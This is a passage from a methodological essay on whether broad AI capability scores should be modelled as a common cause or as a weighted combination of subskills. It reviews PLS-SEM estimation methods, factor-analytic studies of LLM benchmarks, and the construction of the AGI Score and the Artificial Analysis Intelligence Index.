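One solution is to keep the repeated items but draw the arrows from compute to the three subskills. Compute's effect on agentic capability is then the sum of its indirect effects through the subskills. Each indirect effect is compute's effect on a subskill multiplied by that subskill's weight. SmartPLS lists this total-effects analysis among its methods.

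The two-stage approach avoids the competition differently. The first stage estimates each system's scores on the three subskills. In the second stage, those three scores replace the sixty items as the measures of agentic capability. Because the subskills now make up the capability score instead of predicting it alongside compute, the regression on compute has variance left to explain. SmartPLS distinguishes an embedded version, which takes the scores from a repeated-indicators model, from a disjoint version, which leaves the broad construct out of the first stage.

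A third approach, the hybrid, is rarely used. It assigns half of each subskill's items to the subskill and the other half to the broad construct.

### The three-stage correction

None of these PLS routes allows for unreliable scores. In van Riel, Henseler and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating hierarchical constructs using consistent partial least squares*, the remedy has three stages and ten steps. Applied to the running example, they are:

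1. Estimate a model with the three subskills and the outside variables but without agentic capability. Use consistent PLS, which corrects the correlations between reflective constructs for unreliability.
2. Check how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations, and go on only if the subskills are sound.
3. Save each system's subskill scores.
4. Record each subskill's reliability and the corrected correlations between subskills.
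5. Build agentic capability from the saved scores, with estimated or preset weights.
6. Check the fit again. Poor fit at this point is evidence against using a single total.
7. Calculate the reliability of the total.
8. Estimate the model again with that reliability entered as a known value.
9. Read off the corrected effects, and resample the data to get confidence intervals.
10. Correct the weights.

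Step 7 uses the same formula as the worked example, written in matrix form. The paper puts the subskill reliabilities on the diagonal of the correlation matrix and describes the other entries as corrected correlations, but they should be the correlations between the observed scores. Using corrected correlations would change the worked example's reliability from 0.85 to 0.98. The paper's simulation gives the reported answer only with uncorrected correlations, so the error seems to be in the description, not the calculation.

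Step 10 corrects for unreliability, which distorts estimated weights as well as shrinking effects. Suppose an outcome depends equally on the three true subskills, and the observed scores have the reliabilities and correlations of the worked example. A regression on the observed scores would give debugging 38.5 percent of the total weight, planning 34.9 percent and information search 26.6 percent. Information search loses weight only because its tasks are noisy. The correction divides each subskill's correlation with the total by the square root of the subskill's reliability, then reruns the regression with the corrected correlations between subskills, which restores equal weights in this example.

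To compare the methods, van Riel and colleagues built an artificial data set in which an outside cause affects the broad construct with a strength of 0.400, and the broad construct affects an outcome with a strength of 0.600. The methods gave these estimates:

| Method | Effect of outside cause | Effect on outcome | Weights of the three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.300, 0.500, 0.600 |
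| Repeated indicators | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.275, 0.597, 0.550 |
| Repeated indicators, total effects | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.274, 0.600, 0.548 |
| Hybrid | 0.084 | 0.470 | 0.205, 0.449, 0.409 |
| Two-stage | 0.335 | 0.502 | 0.302, 0.532, 0.604 |
| Three-stage | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.300, 0.500, 0.600 |

The repeated-indicators method failed to detect the effect of the outside cause, and the subskills explained 100 percent of the variance in the broad construct. The two-stage method detected the effect but underestimated it by about a sixth, because the scores are not perfectly reliable. The simulated loadings imply a reliability of 0.813 for the outside cause's score and 0.862 for the total, which reduces the true effect of 0.400 to $0.400 \times \sqrt{0.813 \times 0.862} = 0.335$.

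The three-stage method's perfect row needs some caution because the simulation used 100 observations adjusted so that their correlations equalled the true ones exactly. This removes sampling error, so the results can fairly show each method's bias but not compare the methods' precision. Resampling those 100 cases gave a 95 percent interval of 0.193 to 0.597 around the estimate of 0.400. The three simulated components were also equally reliable, which is probably why the two-stage weights were so close to the true ones. With unequal reliabilities, as in the worked example, they would be further off.

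Van Riel and colleagues also reanalysed real data from a survey of 200 shoppers, in which "store image" consists of perceptions of a shop's layout, merchandise and personnel. Repeated indicators with total effects gave merchandise a weight of 0.579 and personnel 0.390, which would suggest that a shopkeeper should attend to merchandise first. The three-stage method gave them nearly equal weights, 0.509 and 0.480. Nobody knows the true weights, so the survey shows only that the choice of method affects the conclusion.

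Van Riel and colleagues recommend dropping the other approaches for this type of construct, but the field hasn't followed. *How to Specify, Estimate, and Validate Higher-Order Constructs in PLS-SEM*, the 2019 guidelines by Sarstedt, Hair and colleagues, teaches the repeated-indicators and two-stage approaches, and so does the SmartPLS documentation. Both sides have an interest in software. Jörg Henseler declares a financial interest in ADANCO, the program that carries out the three-stage method, and Christian Ringle, a co-author of the 2019 guidelines, is one of the creators of SmartPLS. The case for the correction doesn't depend on either program, though, because dividing by the square root of a reliability is a standard adjustment that researchers can make by hand. A better reason to hesitate, which van Riel and colleagues raise themselves, is that estimating a model in separate stages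 may give less trustworthy confidence intervals than estimating it all at once.

### What AI data allow

These methods come from fields where a researcher can usually survey a few hundred unrelated people. An AI evaluator has a limited number of systems, many of them closely related, and most have scores on only some of the tests.

The shortage of systems limits how many benchmarks an evaluator can include. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used only ten in its factor analysis of 156 language models, partly because each benchmark needed scores from more than 100 models. High correlations between subskills make the shortage worse, because few systems are then good at one subskill and poor at another. The twelve benchmarks in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) have an average correlation of 0.79. If three subskills correlated that strongly, the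 standard error of each estimated weight would be about 1.7 times as large as at a correlation of 0.3, other things equal. For highly correlated components, van Riel and colleagues suggest Mode A, which gives more stable weights, but those weights no longer show what each component adds to the others.

The same model can appear several times in Zhu's data, because each case is one base model under one reasoning or effort setting. Zhu keeps these as separate cases, calls that the more conservative choice, and, as a check, also reduces them to one row per base model. Keeping them separate is probably less conservative for confidence intervals, because rows from the same model tend to be similar and so add less information than the same number of independent rows.

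*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) shows that the number of models can greatly overstate the number of independent cases. Its 21 publicly available models with the Llama-7B architecture fall into six families, each made up of one model trained from scratch and any models derived from it. If all 21 were independent, an observed correlation of 0.30 between two subskills would be compatible with true values from about −0.15 to 0.65. With only six independent cases, the range would be −0.68 to 0.89. The true uncertainty lies somewhere between, depending on how much the derived models differ from their parents. Evaluators can account for this by resampling whole families instead of single models when calculating intervals.

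Missing scores have the same effect as dropped measures. A system that has skipped a few debugging tasks still gets a usable debugging score, but one that has taken none of the information-search tests gets a total for a different construct. If nobody had run its weakest test, System A from the earlier example would score 0.15 higher.

Zhu uses only configurations with complete scores, which leaves 96 of 548. The gaps are not random, since scores are missing most often for tests of professional and agentic work, so Zhu limits the conclusions to systems that have taken those tests. Each extra component further reduces the number of complete cases. Zhu left the battery's only multimodal benchmark out of the main analysis because requiring it would have removed almost a third of the remaining cases.

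With data like these, estimated weights will often be too imprecise to use, and the three-stage correction cannot repair that, because it removes bias and not sampling error. Fixed weights avoid the problem. An evaluator can then also calculate the error in one system's total without any sample of systems, by treating the tasks as a random draw from a larger pool. A pass rate $p$ on $n$ independent tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the standard error of the weighted total is

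$$\mathrm{SE}_C = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{n_j}}$$

With equal weights, system B led system A by 0.65 to 0.60. If their subskill scores are pass rates on twenty tasks each, the standard errors are 0.055 for A's total and 0.059 for B's, and the standard error of the difference is 0.080. B's lead of 0.05 is smaller than that, so it could easily be due to chance. If the pass rates stayed the same, the evaluator would need about 200 tasks per subskill for the lead to reach the usual 95 percent threshold. Giving both systems the same tasks would reduce that number if they tended to fail on the same ones.

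## Is a broad AI capability the common cause of subskills or a combination of them?

The calculations so far treated agentic capability as a combination of debugging, planning and information search. It can also be defined as a general capacity for pursuing goals that shows up in all three. Both definitions can produce the same ranking of systems, but they differ on whether improving a single subskill also improves agentic capability.

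### Training one subskill in isolation

Suppose developers train a system further on faulty programs. Its debugging skill rises by one standard deviation, while its planning and information search don't change. If agentic capability is the plain average of the three skills, it has risen by a third of a standard deviation. If agentic capability is their common cause, it hasn't risen, because a rise in the cause would have lifted all three. The training must have affected only the part of debugging that is separate from agentic capability, and the debugging score now overstates that capability.

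A lack of transfer therefore doesn't refute a common cause. Where training does transfer, the common-cause reading makes a sharper prediction. In the Type I equation, a one-unit rise in $C$ raises subskill $j$ by its loading $\beta_j$. With the earlier loadings of 0.7 for planning and 0.6 for information search, training that raises $C$ by half a standard deviation raises planning by 0.35 and information search by 0.30. Other training might raise $C$ by more or less, but the two gains should keep the same proportion:

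$$\frac{\Delta\eta_2}{\Delta\eta_3} = \frac{\beta_2}{\beta_3}$$

The combination reading only specifies how to add the subskills up, so any amount of transfer between them is compatible with it.

On a third view, the subskills support one another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, describes general intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster, which is philosophers of science's term for properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members of a species, for example, share many traits because they interbreed and have common ancestors. In an AI system, the ability to store what it learns would let it build up knowledge, which would give it more information to reason with.

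Reynolds distinguishes three ways an ability can be central to such a cluster. Other abilities may be built on it, its loss may damage them, or its improvement may make the whole system more stable. An ability can be central in one way but not another. For example, few other abilities are built on processing speed, but losing speed might hurt performance everywhere. Transfer within a cluster should therefore be uneven, and often stronger in one direction than the other. Better planning might help a system debug a large program, but better debugging might do little for its planning.

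| Result of training on debugging | One common cause | Combination | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only debugging improves | The training missed the cause, so the capability is unchanged | The capability rises by debugging's weight times the gain | Debugging gives the other subskills little support |
| Planning and information search improve in proportion to their loadings | The capability rose | The capability rises by the weighted gains | Possible, but other training should give other proportions |
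| Planning improves and information search doesn't | Evidence against a single cause, unless the exercises also taught planning | The capability rises by the weighted gains | Expected if debugging supports planning |

Reynolds also proposes measuring whether a system's profile of strengths and weaknesses stays the same after a disturbance, such as a delay or the removal of an external database. An evaluator correlates the ability scores from before and after each disturbance, averages the correlations to get $\bar r$, and reports $(1+\bar r)/2$. This index is less useful for choosing between the three views than Reynolds's other suggestion, to degrade one ability and measure the rest, because unrelated skills can each be stable by themselves. The index would also stay at 1 if every score fell by half, since the profile's shape would be the same.

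### Evidence for one dominant dimension

Researchers who argue for a common cause usually start from the fact that systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests. Scores on different tests had a mean correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for this pattern and correlated at about 0.6 with model size.

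Correlations that high almost guarantee a dominant dimension. If $p$ tests all correlate at $\bar r$, the strongest dimension accounts for a share $(1+(p-1)\bar r)/p$ of their total variance, which is 75 percent for twelve tests at 0.73. Reporting that one factor explains most of the variance therefore adds little to reporting the correlations.

Ryan Kearns suspected that such factors mostly reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, he analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language problems. He extracted five factors, and the largest accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the subtasks share (the communal variance). The number of parameters (a model's adjustable values, and the usual measure of its size) explained about 47 percent of the variation in that factor. The mean correlation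 between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from each model's size.

That fall is about what would be expected if size explained 31 percent of the variance in every subtask, since $(0.64-0.31)/(1-0.31)=0.48$. This is consistent with Kearns's separate estimates for the subtasks, which range from 12 to 52 percent. Three quarters of the original correlation remained after the adjustment.

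Kearns concludes that scale best explains the general factor and that a separate general ability is illusory, but his results support a weaker claim. When he added size to the statistical model and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and the 100 percent ceiling, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41, 36 and 14 percent of the variance. Rescaling alone gave 41, 37 and 14 percent, so adding size did not cause the split. The strongest dimension in the correlations accounted for 62 percent of the total variance before Kearns removed the effect of size and still accounted for 49 percent afterwards.

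Zhu repeated the exercise on newer systems, using a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Zhu kept the 421 configurations with scores on enough benchmarks, but the main tests use only the 96 with complete scores. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid or agentic work, such as professional assignments, command-line tasks and banking workflows. Zhu calls these economic benchmarks and asks whether they measure anything beyond general test performance. Zhu set thresholds beforehand for the study's four hypotheses, one of which has two parts.

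| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of communal variance | 74.5% | Supported |
| That factor tracks release date | $R^2$ of at least 0.30, the highest of any factor | 0.505 | Supported |
| Adjusting for date shrinks its share | A fall of at least 15 points | 14.9 points (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7) | Missed |
| The economic benchmarks form a factor of their own after the adjustment | A retained factor on which all four load at 0.40 or more, and more strongly than on any other | Only one factor retained | Not supported |
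| Several factors predict an economic benchmark better than one index does | An improvement whose interval excludes zero, on most of the four | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Supported with linear methods only |

To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. Only the first factor passed. It explained as much variance as 9.53 average benchmarks, above the threshold of 1.79, while the second explained as much as 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The 74.5 percent comes from a separate extraction of three factors, because with a single factor the share would be 100 percent by definition.

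Zhu regressed each benchmark on release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The narrow miss on the 15-point threshold matters little, because Zhu discloses that the threshold came from a misreading of Kearns, in which controlling for size alone lowered the dominant share from 72 to 41 percent. The size of the fall also depends on the sample. It was 24.1 points with one row per base model and 16.5 points on the 58 configurations with known training compute. Adding compute to the adjustment reduced the 16.5 to 9.3. The fall can get smaller even though the joint adjustment removes at least as much variance from each benchmark, because the share is a ratio of fitted quantities. This makes the share a shaky measure of how much of the general factor is due to time.

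Zhu's fifth result seems at first to contradict the others. Zhu withheld one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, summarised either as their average or as three factor scores. With ridge regression, a linear method, the average explained 77.1 percent of the variance in the economic benchmarks and the three factors explained 80.8 percent. The gain averaged 4.8 percentage points on the eight other benchmarks, so it is not limited to economic work. Elastic net, another linear method, gave nearly the same gain on the economic benchmarks. With random forests and gradient boosting, which predict by splitting the cases at thresholds, the three factors did worse than the average, by 23 and 18 points. Those methods also predicted less accurately overall.

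Zhu infers that the battery has structure that a single index misses. That is plausible, but a single common cause could produce the same gain. If the benchmarks reflect one capacity with different strengths, an equal-weight average is not the best estimate of it, and three factor scores let the regression find better weights. A fairer test would compare the three scores with one well-estimated weighted index. Zhu did try the first factor alone, but it explained only 11 percent of the variance. It was probably a poor estimate of the general dimension, since a good one should have done about as well as the average, and Zhu notes elsewhere that the data only weakly determine the factor's direction.

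### Evidence for several dimensions

Other studies extract more factors. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues reported three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), Maimon, Cohen and colleagues found eight across 60 models and 44 tasks, and gave them names such as "long-document comprehension" and "precision and fidelity".

These counts depend heavily on the rule for keeping factors. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor that explains more variance than one average test, with a requirement that the factors together explain 85 percent of the variance. On Zhu's data, Kaiser's rule keeps one factor, as does parallel analysis, which keeps factors stronger than those found in random data. A criterion that rewards better fit keeps four. The counts also depend on sample size. With Kearns's thousands of models, random data produce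 factors only slightly stronger than one average test, so weaker factors pass, and parallel analysis kept five. Maimon and colleagues state that they are not claiming a uniquely correct number of skills.

The method Maimon and colleagues use also assumes that the eight skills are uncorrelated, so it leaves no correlation among them for a common cause to explain. When Zhu extracted three factors and let them correlate, two of the three pairs correlated at 0.67 and 0.72. Maimon and colleagues do show that two models with nearly identical ratings on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, can have quite different skill profiles. This fits the view that a broad capability is a combination of skills, but it could also happen with a common cause if much of the variation in each skill were specific to that skill.

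Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, studied how skills grow with a model's size and training data, using hundreds of models and twelve benchmarks. They found that a separate trend for each skill described the data better than one overall trend, which is some evidence against the idea that scale acts only through a single capacity. But they didn't discover the skills in the data, because they chose in advance certain benchmarks that each measure only one skill. Without that choice, many different sets of skills would have fit equally well.

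Michael Hardy and colleagues make the most direct comparison of structures in *AI Cartography*, where they fit six to responses from the Open LLM Leaderboard. One is a Type I model, in which a general factor causes a separate skill for each benchmark. They favour a bifactor model, in which every item reflects both the general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark, with no causal order between the two factors. The two models fit almost equally well. Both have an RMSEA, a measure of misfit, of 0.05, compared with 0.06 for a general factor alone and 0.09 for unrelated benchmark skills. On held-out responses, the average error was 0.21 for the bifactor model and 0.24 for Type I.

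These results favour a general dimension plus something specific to each benchmark, but they provide less evidence on whether that specific part is a skill. Meera Desai and colleagues investigated this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks, excluding those with formatting problems or little spread between models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and checked whether model rankings agreed more within a concept than across concepts.

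Desai and colleagues predicted which items a model would pass, using either one ability shared by a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen failure. Separate abilities improved the AUC by 0.016 on average for two reasoning benchmarks, and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped less than separating one reasoning test from another.

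The method can detect separate abilities where they exist, so its failure to separate reasoning from knowledge can't simply be due to insensitivity. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it declines harmless ones. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, and modeling the two as separate abilities improved the AUC by 0.062.

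This is a problem for both readings, since each needs subskills that evaluators can tell apart. If the scores for "reasoning" and "knowledge" carry the same information, their average covers less than it appears to, and treating their agreement as support for a common cause counts one ability twice. However, Desai and colleagues excluded tasks with more than one exchange, so their results don't show whether debugging, planning and information search are equally hard to distinguish in agentic work.

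In their safety results, by contrast, rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed weakly. This could mean that the tests are poor or that evaluators are using one word for several properties. Desai and colleagues give the Apgar score as a comparison. It rates a newborn on five signs, including heart rate and breathing, and these signs need not correlate for the total to be useful.

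### Why correlations can't settle it

High correlations between subskills are weak evidence for a common cause, because several other things can produce them. Zhu makes this point about release date, noting that the benchmarks could measure one capability or several that have improved together. If release date explains half the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated skills, they will correlate at $\sqrt{0.5}\times\sqrt{0.5}=0.5$ across a leaderboard that mixes old and new systems.

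Model size and training data work in the same way. A developer who buys better examples of both code repair and web browsing will improve debugging and information search together, even if neither skill helps the other. Hardy and colleagues add that leaderboards include many related models, which pulls the estimated structure towards the pattern of strengths shared by the most common model families.

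Tests can also rank models similarly because they are scored in the same way. Desai and colleagues ran a regression on reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that a shared answer format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they compared benchmarks scored by an AI judge with all others, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. If AI judges reward a confident style, for example, confident models would tend to rank higher on every test that uses such a judge.

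Controlling for size or date is only right under some assumptions about causation. If size improves each subskill separately, with no general capacity involved, controlling for it removes a nuisance. But if larger models have more general capacity, which then raises every subskill, controlling for size removes part of the capability that the evaluator wants to detect. Kearns's fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is compatible with both, so the correlation with size can't show that the general factor is only a stand-in for size. Zhu accepts that adjusting for date has the same problem, because newer models really are better.

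A correlation that remains after an adjustment does not prove a common cause either, since the adjustment accounts only for the variables the researcher included. Desai and colleagues found similar patterns in models from before and after October 2024, which makes it less likely that release date alone explains their results. However, training data and methods differ between developers within each period.

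Even undistorted correlations couldn't count for or against the combination reading, because a Type II construct allows any pattern of them.

### Reflective, formative or fictional

A broad score may also be neither a common cause nor a meaningful combination. Brauer, Day and Graham (2026), in *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*, call such a score a measurement fiction, a label for correlated things that have no unified cause. They argue that reflective, formative and fictional constructs can all show good loadings, good fit and significant predictions, so these checks can't reliably distinguish them.

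Brauer and colleagues studied self-control, which criminologists usually treat as a single trait that causes people's answers to a questionnaire. *Unobservable Assumptions*, an earlier version of the study, describes the data as answers to a twelve-item scale from 30 countries. They ran increasingly strict tests of whether the answers reflect one trait, the last of which checked whether supposedly interchangeable items identify the same individuals. They concluded that the answers don't reflect one trait, but they couldn't tell whether self-control is a composite or a fiction.

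An evaluator could run a similar check on AI systems. If agentic capability is a common cause and two benchmarks are equally good measures of it, they should mostly pick out the same systems. For normally distributed scores with a correlation $\rho$, the chance that a system in the top half on one benchmark is also in the top half on the other is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79, the mean in Zhu's data, 79 percent of the systems in the top half on one would also be in the top half on the other. At 0.48, the mean in Kearns's data after he removed the effect of size, the share would be 66 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. Random error accounts for some of the disagreement, so the evaluator should first rerun each benchmark and see how often systems change halves between runs.

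If the benchmarks disagree far more than their reruns do, a single common cause becomes doubtful. The evaluator then has to explain what makes a sum of debugging, planning and information search more than a label, which Brauer and colleagues couldn't do for self-control. There should be a reason for including those three skills and not others. The sum should also be useful, for instance by predicting success on long projects about as well as the three separate scores do. The earlier test with two outcomes checks this. If the sum fails it, an evaluator loses nothing by dropping the word "agentic" and reporting the three scores.

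Some uses of a total don't require choosing between the reflective and formative readings. *Constructed Measures and Causal Inference* (VanderWeele, 2021) proposes a causal interpretation of associations between a constructed measure and later outcomes that applies under both. A company could therefore ask whether choosing systems with higher agentic totals leads to more finished projects. It couldn't infer that raising the total by training only debugging would have the same effect, since the systems in its records may have reached their totals by improving all three subskills.

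### Experiments that would separate the readings

The leaderboards don't include cases where someone deliberately changes one subskill and measures the others. Kearns says his data can't support causal claims and suggests experiments that alter the internal circuits linked to a capability. Developers could also experiment with training.

Developers would start from several copies of one base model, so that size, release date and earlier training data are identical. They would give one copy extra training on debugging, one on planning, one on information search and one on tool use. A control copy would get the same amount of training on unrelated material. The developers would then test every copy on all four subskills and subtract the control's scores.

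The test of proportions requires at least four subskills. With three, only the debugging run leaves both planning and information search untrained, so there is no second run in which to compare the ratio of their gains. If debugging training raises planning by 0.14 standard deviations and information search by 0.12, and tool-use training raises them by 0.07 and 0.06, both runs give the seven-to-six ratio that the loadings imply, as a single common cause requires. If tool-use training instead raised planning by 0.07 and information search by 0.20, a single common cause couldn't explain both runs, but a cluster in which tool use supports information search could.

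If no training run improves any subskill except the one it targets, the developers have found no sign that the subskills support one another, and any common cause would have to be one that their training doesn't affect. Such a cause could still exist, but it would be of little use in deciding what to train. It would then be simpler to define agentic capability as a sum of its subskills.

Transfer effects may be small, so such an experiment needs many tasks. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of five percentage points from a pass rate near 50 percent, the developers would need about 1,570 independent tasks per subskill for each copy. They could use fewer by giving every copy the same tasks. They should also repeat each training run, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

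The reverse experiment is to degrade a subskill, which Reynolds thinks would show which abilities the others depend on. If halving a system's reasoning performance also damages its planning and reading, then either planning and reading depend on reasoning or the damage affected something all three share. Because almost any large damage to a model will lower most scores, researchers can compare the result with the effect of disabling a random part of similar size. They can try this on AI systems, though it would be unethical to do it to people.

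An estimate by Hardy and colleagues gives a weak hint about how such experiments might turn out. They estimate that post-training, the stage that adapts a model after its main training, can affect different benchmarks in opposite directions. A single cause with positive loadings can't raise one score and lower another, so at least some of the effect must work through skills specific to each benchmark. But they compared models trained by different people in different ways, and the direction of an effect could change if one team varied a single practice at a time.

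The hardest part of the training experiment is designing exercises that train only debugging. Repairing a large program also involves planning the repair and searching the documentation, so debugging exercises may teach all three subskills directly. Any gains in planning and information search would then look like transfer from a common cause. Developers can reduce this risk by using one-page programs that need no outside information and by checking that the exercises contain no planning or search steps. But narrower exercises are also less likely to improve a general capacity, even if the system has one.

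## Which structure do published AI capability scores have?

An evaluator who publishes a single capability score has chosen a structure, even without naming it. A reader can't identify that structure from the arithmetic alone, because people add up both the answers to reflective questionnaires and the components of formative indices. To classify the score, the reader has to check how the publisher defines it and whether dropping a part would change that definition.

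Many benchmark designers already think of what they measure as a combination of subskills. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the designers' definitions of what they wanted to measure, 61.2 percent described a composite and 36.5 percent a single unified whole. One composite is "agentic capabilities", with sub-abilities such as intent recognition, alignment and structured output generation. None of these three is among the running example's "agentic" subskills, which are debugging, planning and information search.

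Bean and colleagues also present the 61.2 percent as a share of all 445 benchmarks, but it seems more likely to be a share of the 348 with a definition. No whole number out of 445 gives 61.2 percent, but 213 out of 348 does. If the smaller base is right, designers describe the target as composite for 48 percent of all the benchmarks. The share also depends on the reviewers' judgement. On 46 papers that reviewers coded twice, their agreement across all questions averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

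A composite target provides only the upper level of a reflective-formative score. The lower level requires separate items for each part, a requirement that Bean and colleagues include in their checklist for benchmark designers.

### The AGI Score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that is at least as versatile and as proficient in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. Their AGI Score runs from 0 to 100 percent, and 100 means AGI. It has ten domains worth 10 points each. Inside each domain, every narrow ability has a fixed number of points, and there are 47 narrow abilities in all. They scored GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

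| Domain | Points for each narrow ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense, science, social science, history and culture, 2 each | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Reading, writing and English usage, 3 each; letters and words, 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, 2 each | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Induction, 4; deduction and theory of mind (working out what others believe), 2 each; planning and adaptation, 1 each | 0 | 7 |
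| Working memory | Visual, 4; textual, auditory and cross-modal, 2 each | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associative, 4; meaningful and verbatim, 3 each | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency, 6; avoiding hallucinations (made-up facts), 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception, 4; generation, 3; reasoning, 2; spatial scanning, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition, 4; voice, 3; phonetic coding, rhythm and musical judgment, 1 each | 0 | 6 |
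| Speed | Ten simple tasks, such as reading and reacting to a signal, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchical model of human abilities. Researchers developed it over more than a century by giving people many tests and looking for latent abilities that would explain the correlations between scores. In this reflective model, a person's reasoning ability causes their results on induction and deduction tests, and general intelligence, at the top of the hierarchy, influences all the broad abilities.

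Hendrycks and colleagues use the theory's list of abilities but not its causal structure. They weight the ten abilities equally to "prioritize breadth", which is a reason to treat the score as formative. A system without long-term memory storage can't reach 100 percent however well it reasons, because versatility means having all ten abilities. The theory may justify the choice of components, at least for people, but it doesn't provide weights for adding them up, and Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many possible configurations.

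The fixed point values make the level below the domains formative too. In the AGI Score, induction is worth 4 of reasoning's 10 points because Hendrycks and colleagues chose that number, and dropping it would change which abilities the reasoning score covers. In a factor analysis, induction's loading would be estimated from data, and dropping it would mainly make the measurement of reasoning less precise.

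Working memory is the clearest case. GPT-4 has full marks for textual memory and zero for visual, auditory and cross-modal memory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe GPT-4 as unable to process images or sound, so the zeros probably come from missing inputs rather than poor memory. Adding image input could raise visual memory without changing textual memory, so the parts of this domain don't have the same causes. GPT-4 also loses all 20 points for visual and auditory processing because it lacks the same two inputs. With the 8 points lost in working memory, that makes 28 of the 73 points by which GPT-4 falls short of a perfect score.

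The AGI Score comes closest to reflective measurement at the level of tasks, below the narrow abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for an ability, so the ability is something beyond the tasks. But the score has no fixed set of items. Anyone may test a system with the best tasks available and grade it by hand, and they accept that different people could get different totals. Without results from many systems on the same items, nobody can estimate loadings or reliability, and the totals of 27 and 57 have no margin of error.

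Adding up the points also conflicts with how Hendrycks and colleagues describe intelligence. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, but in a sum, ten points for mathematics fully offset zero points for memory storage. They acknowledge that a system scoring 90 percent overall and zero for memory storage would be functionally impaired, and they recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total.

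### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, which runs the leaderboard behind Zhu's data, publishes its own composite, the Intelligence Index. The current version, v5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine tests, with weights set in advance. The table compares these weights, as percentages of the index, with those of v4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June, and those of v4.3, introduced in September.

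| Category | v4.1 (June 2026) | v4.3 (September 2026) | v5.0.1 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, renamed Knowledge Work in v5.0 | 34: GDPval-AA 20, τ³-Banking 14 | 30: AA-Briefcase 15, GDPval-AA 10, AutomationBench-AA 5 | 25: AA-Briefcase 15, AutomationBench-AA 5, GDP.pdf 5 |
| Coding | 24: Terminal-Bench 16, SciCode 8 | 20: Terminal-Bench 10, SciCode 10 | 25: FrontierCode 15, Terminal-Bench 10 |
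| Scientific Reasoning, renamed Science in v5.0 | 24: HLE 12, GPQA 6, CritPt 6 | 20: HLE 10, CritPt 10 | 25: Terminal-Bench-Science 15, CritPt 10 |
| General | 18: AA-Omniscience 12, AA-LCR 6 | 30: AA-Omniscience 15, GDP.pdf 10, AA-LCR 5 | 25: AA-Omniscience 15, HLE-Diamond 10 |

Among the current tests, AA-Briefcase has 91 office tasks from simulated business projects, AutomationBench-AA has workflows across simulated business software, and GDP.pdf has questions about long professional documents. FrontierCode requires changing existing open-source programs, and the two Terminal-Bench tests require work on a command line. CritPt consists of physics problems, and AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond are sets of questions.

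Between v4.1 and v5.0.1, Artificial Analysis dropped or replaced six of the nine tests and moved the other three to new versions. These changes would matter less if the tests were interchangeable measures of one skill, but the meaning of the categories also changed.

In v5.0.1, the company renamed "Agents" to "Knowledge Work" and moved GDP.pdf into it from General. GDP.pdf would not have fit the old name, because systems answer its questions in a single turn without tools. Three agentic tests, in which a system works through many steps with tools, are now under Coding and Science. Comparing the old "Agents" subtotal with the new "Knowledge Work" subtotal would therefore not show whether systems had become more agentic. Agentic tests across all categories make up 50 percent of the index in v4.1, 40 percent in v4.3 and 60 percent in v5.0.1.

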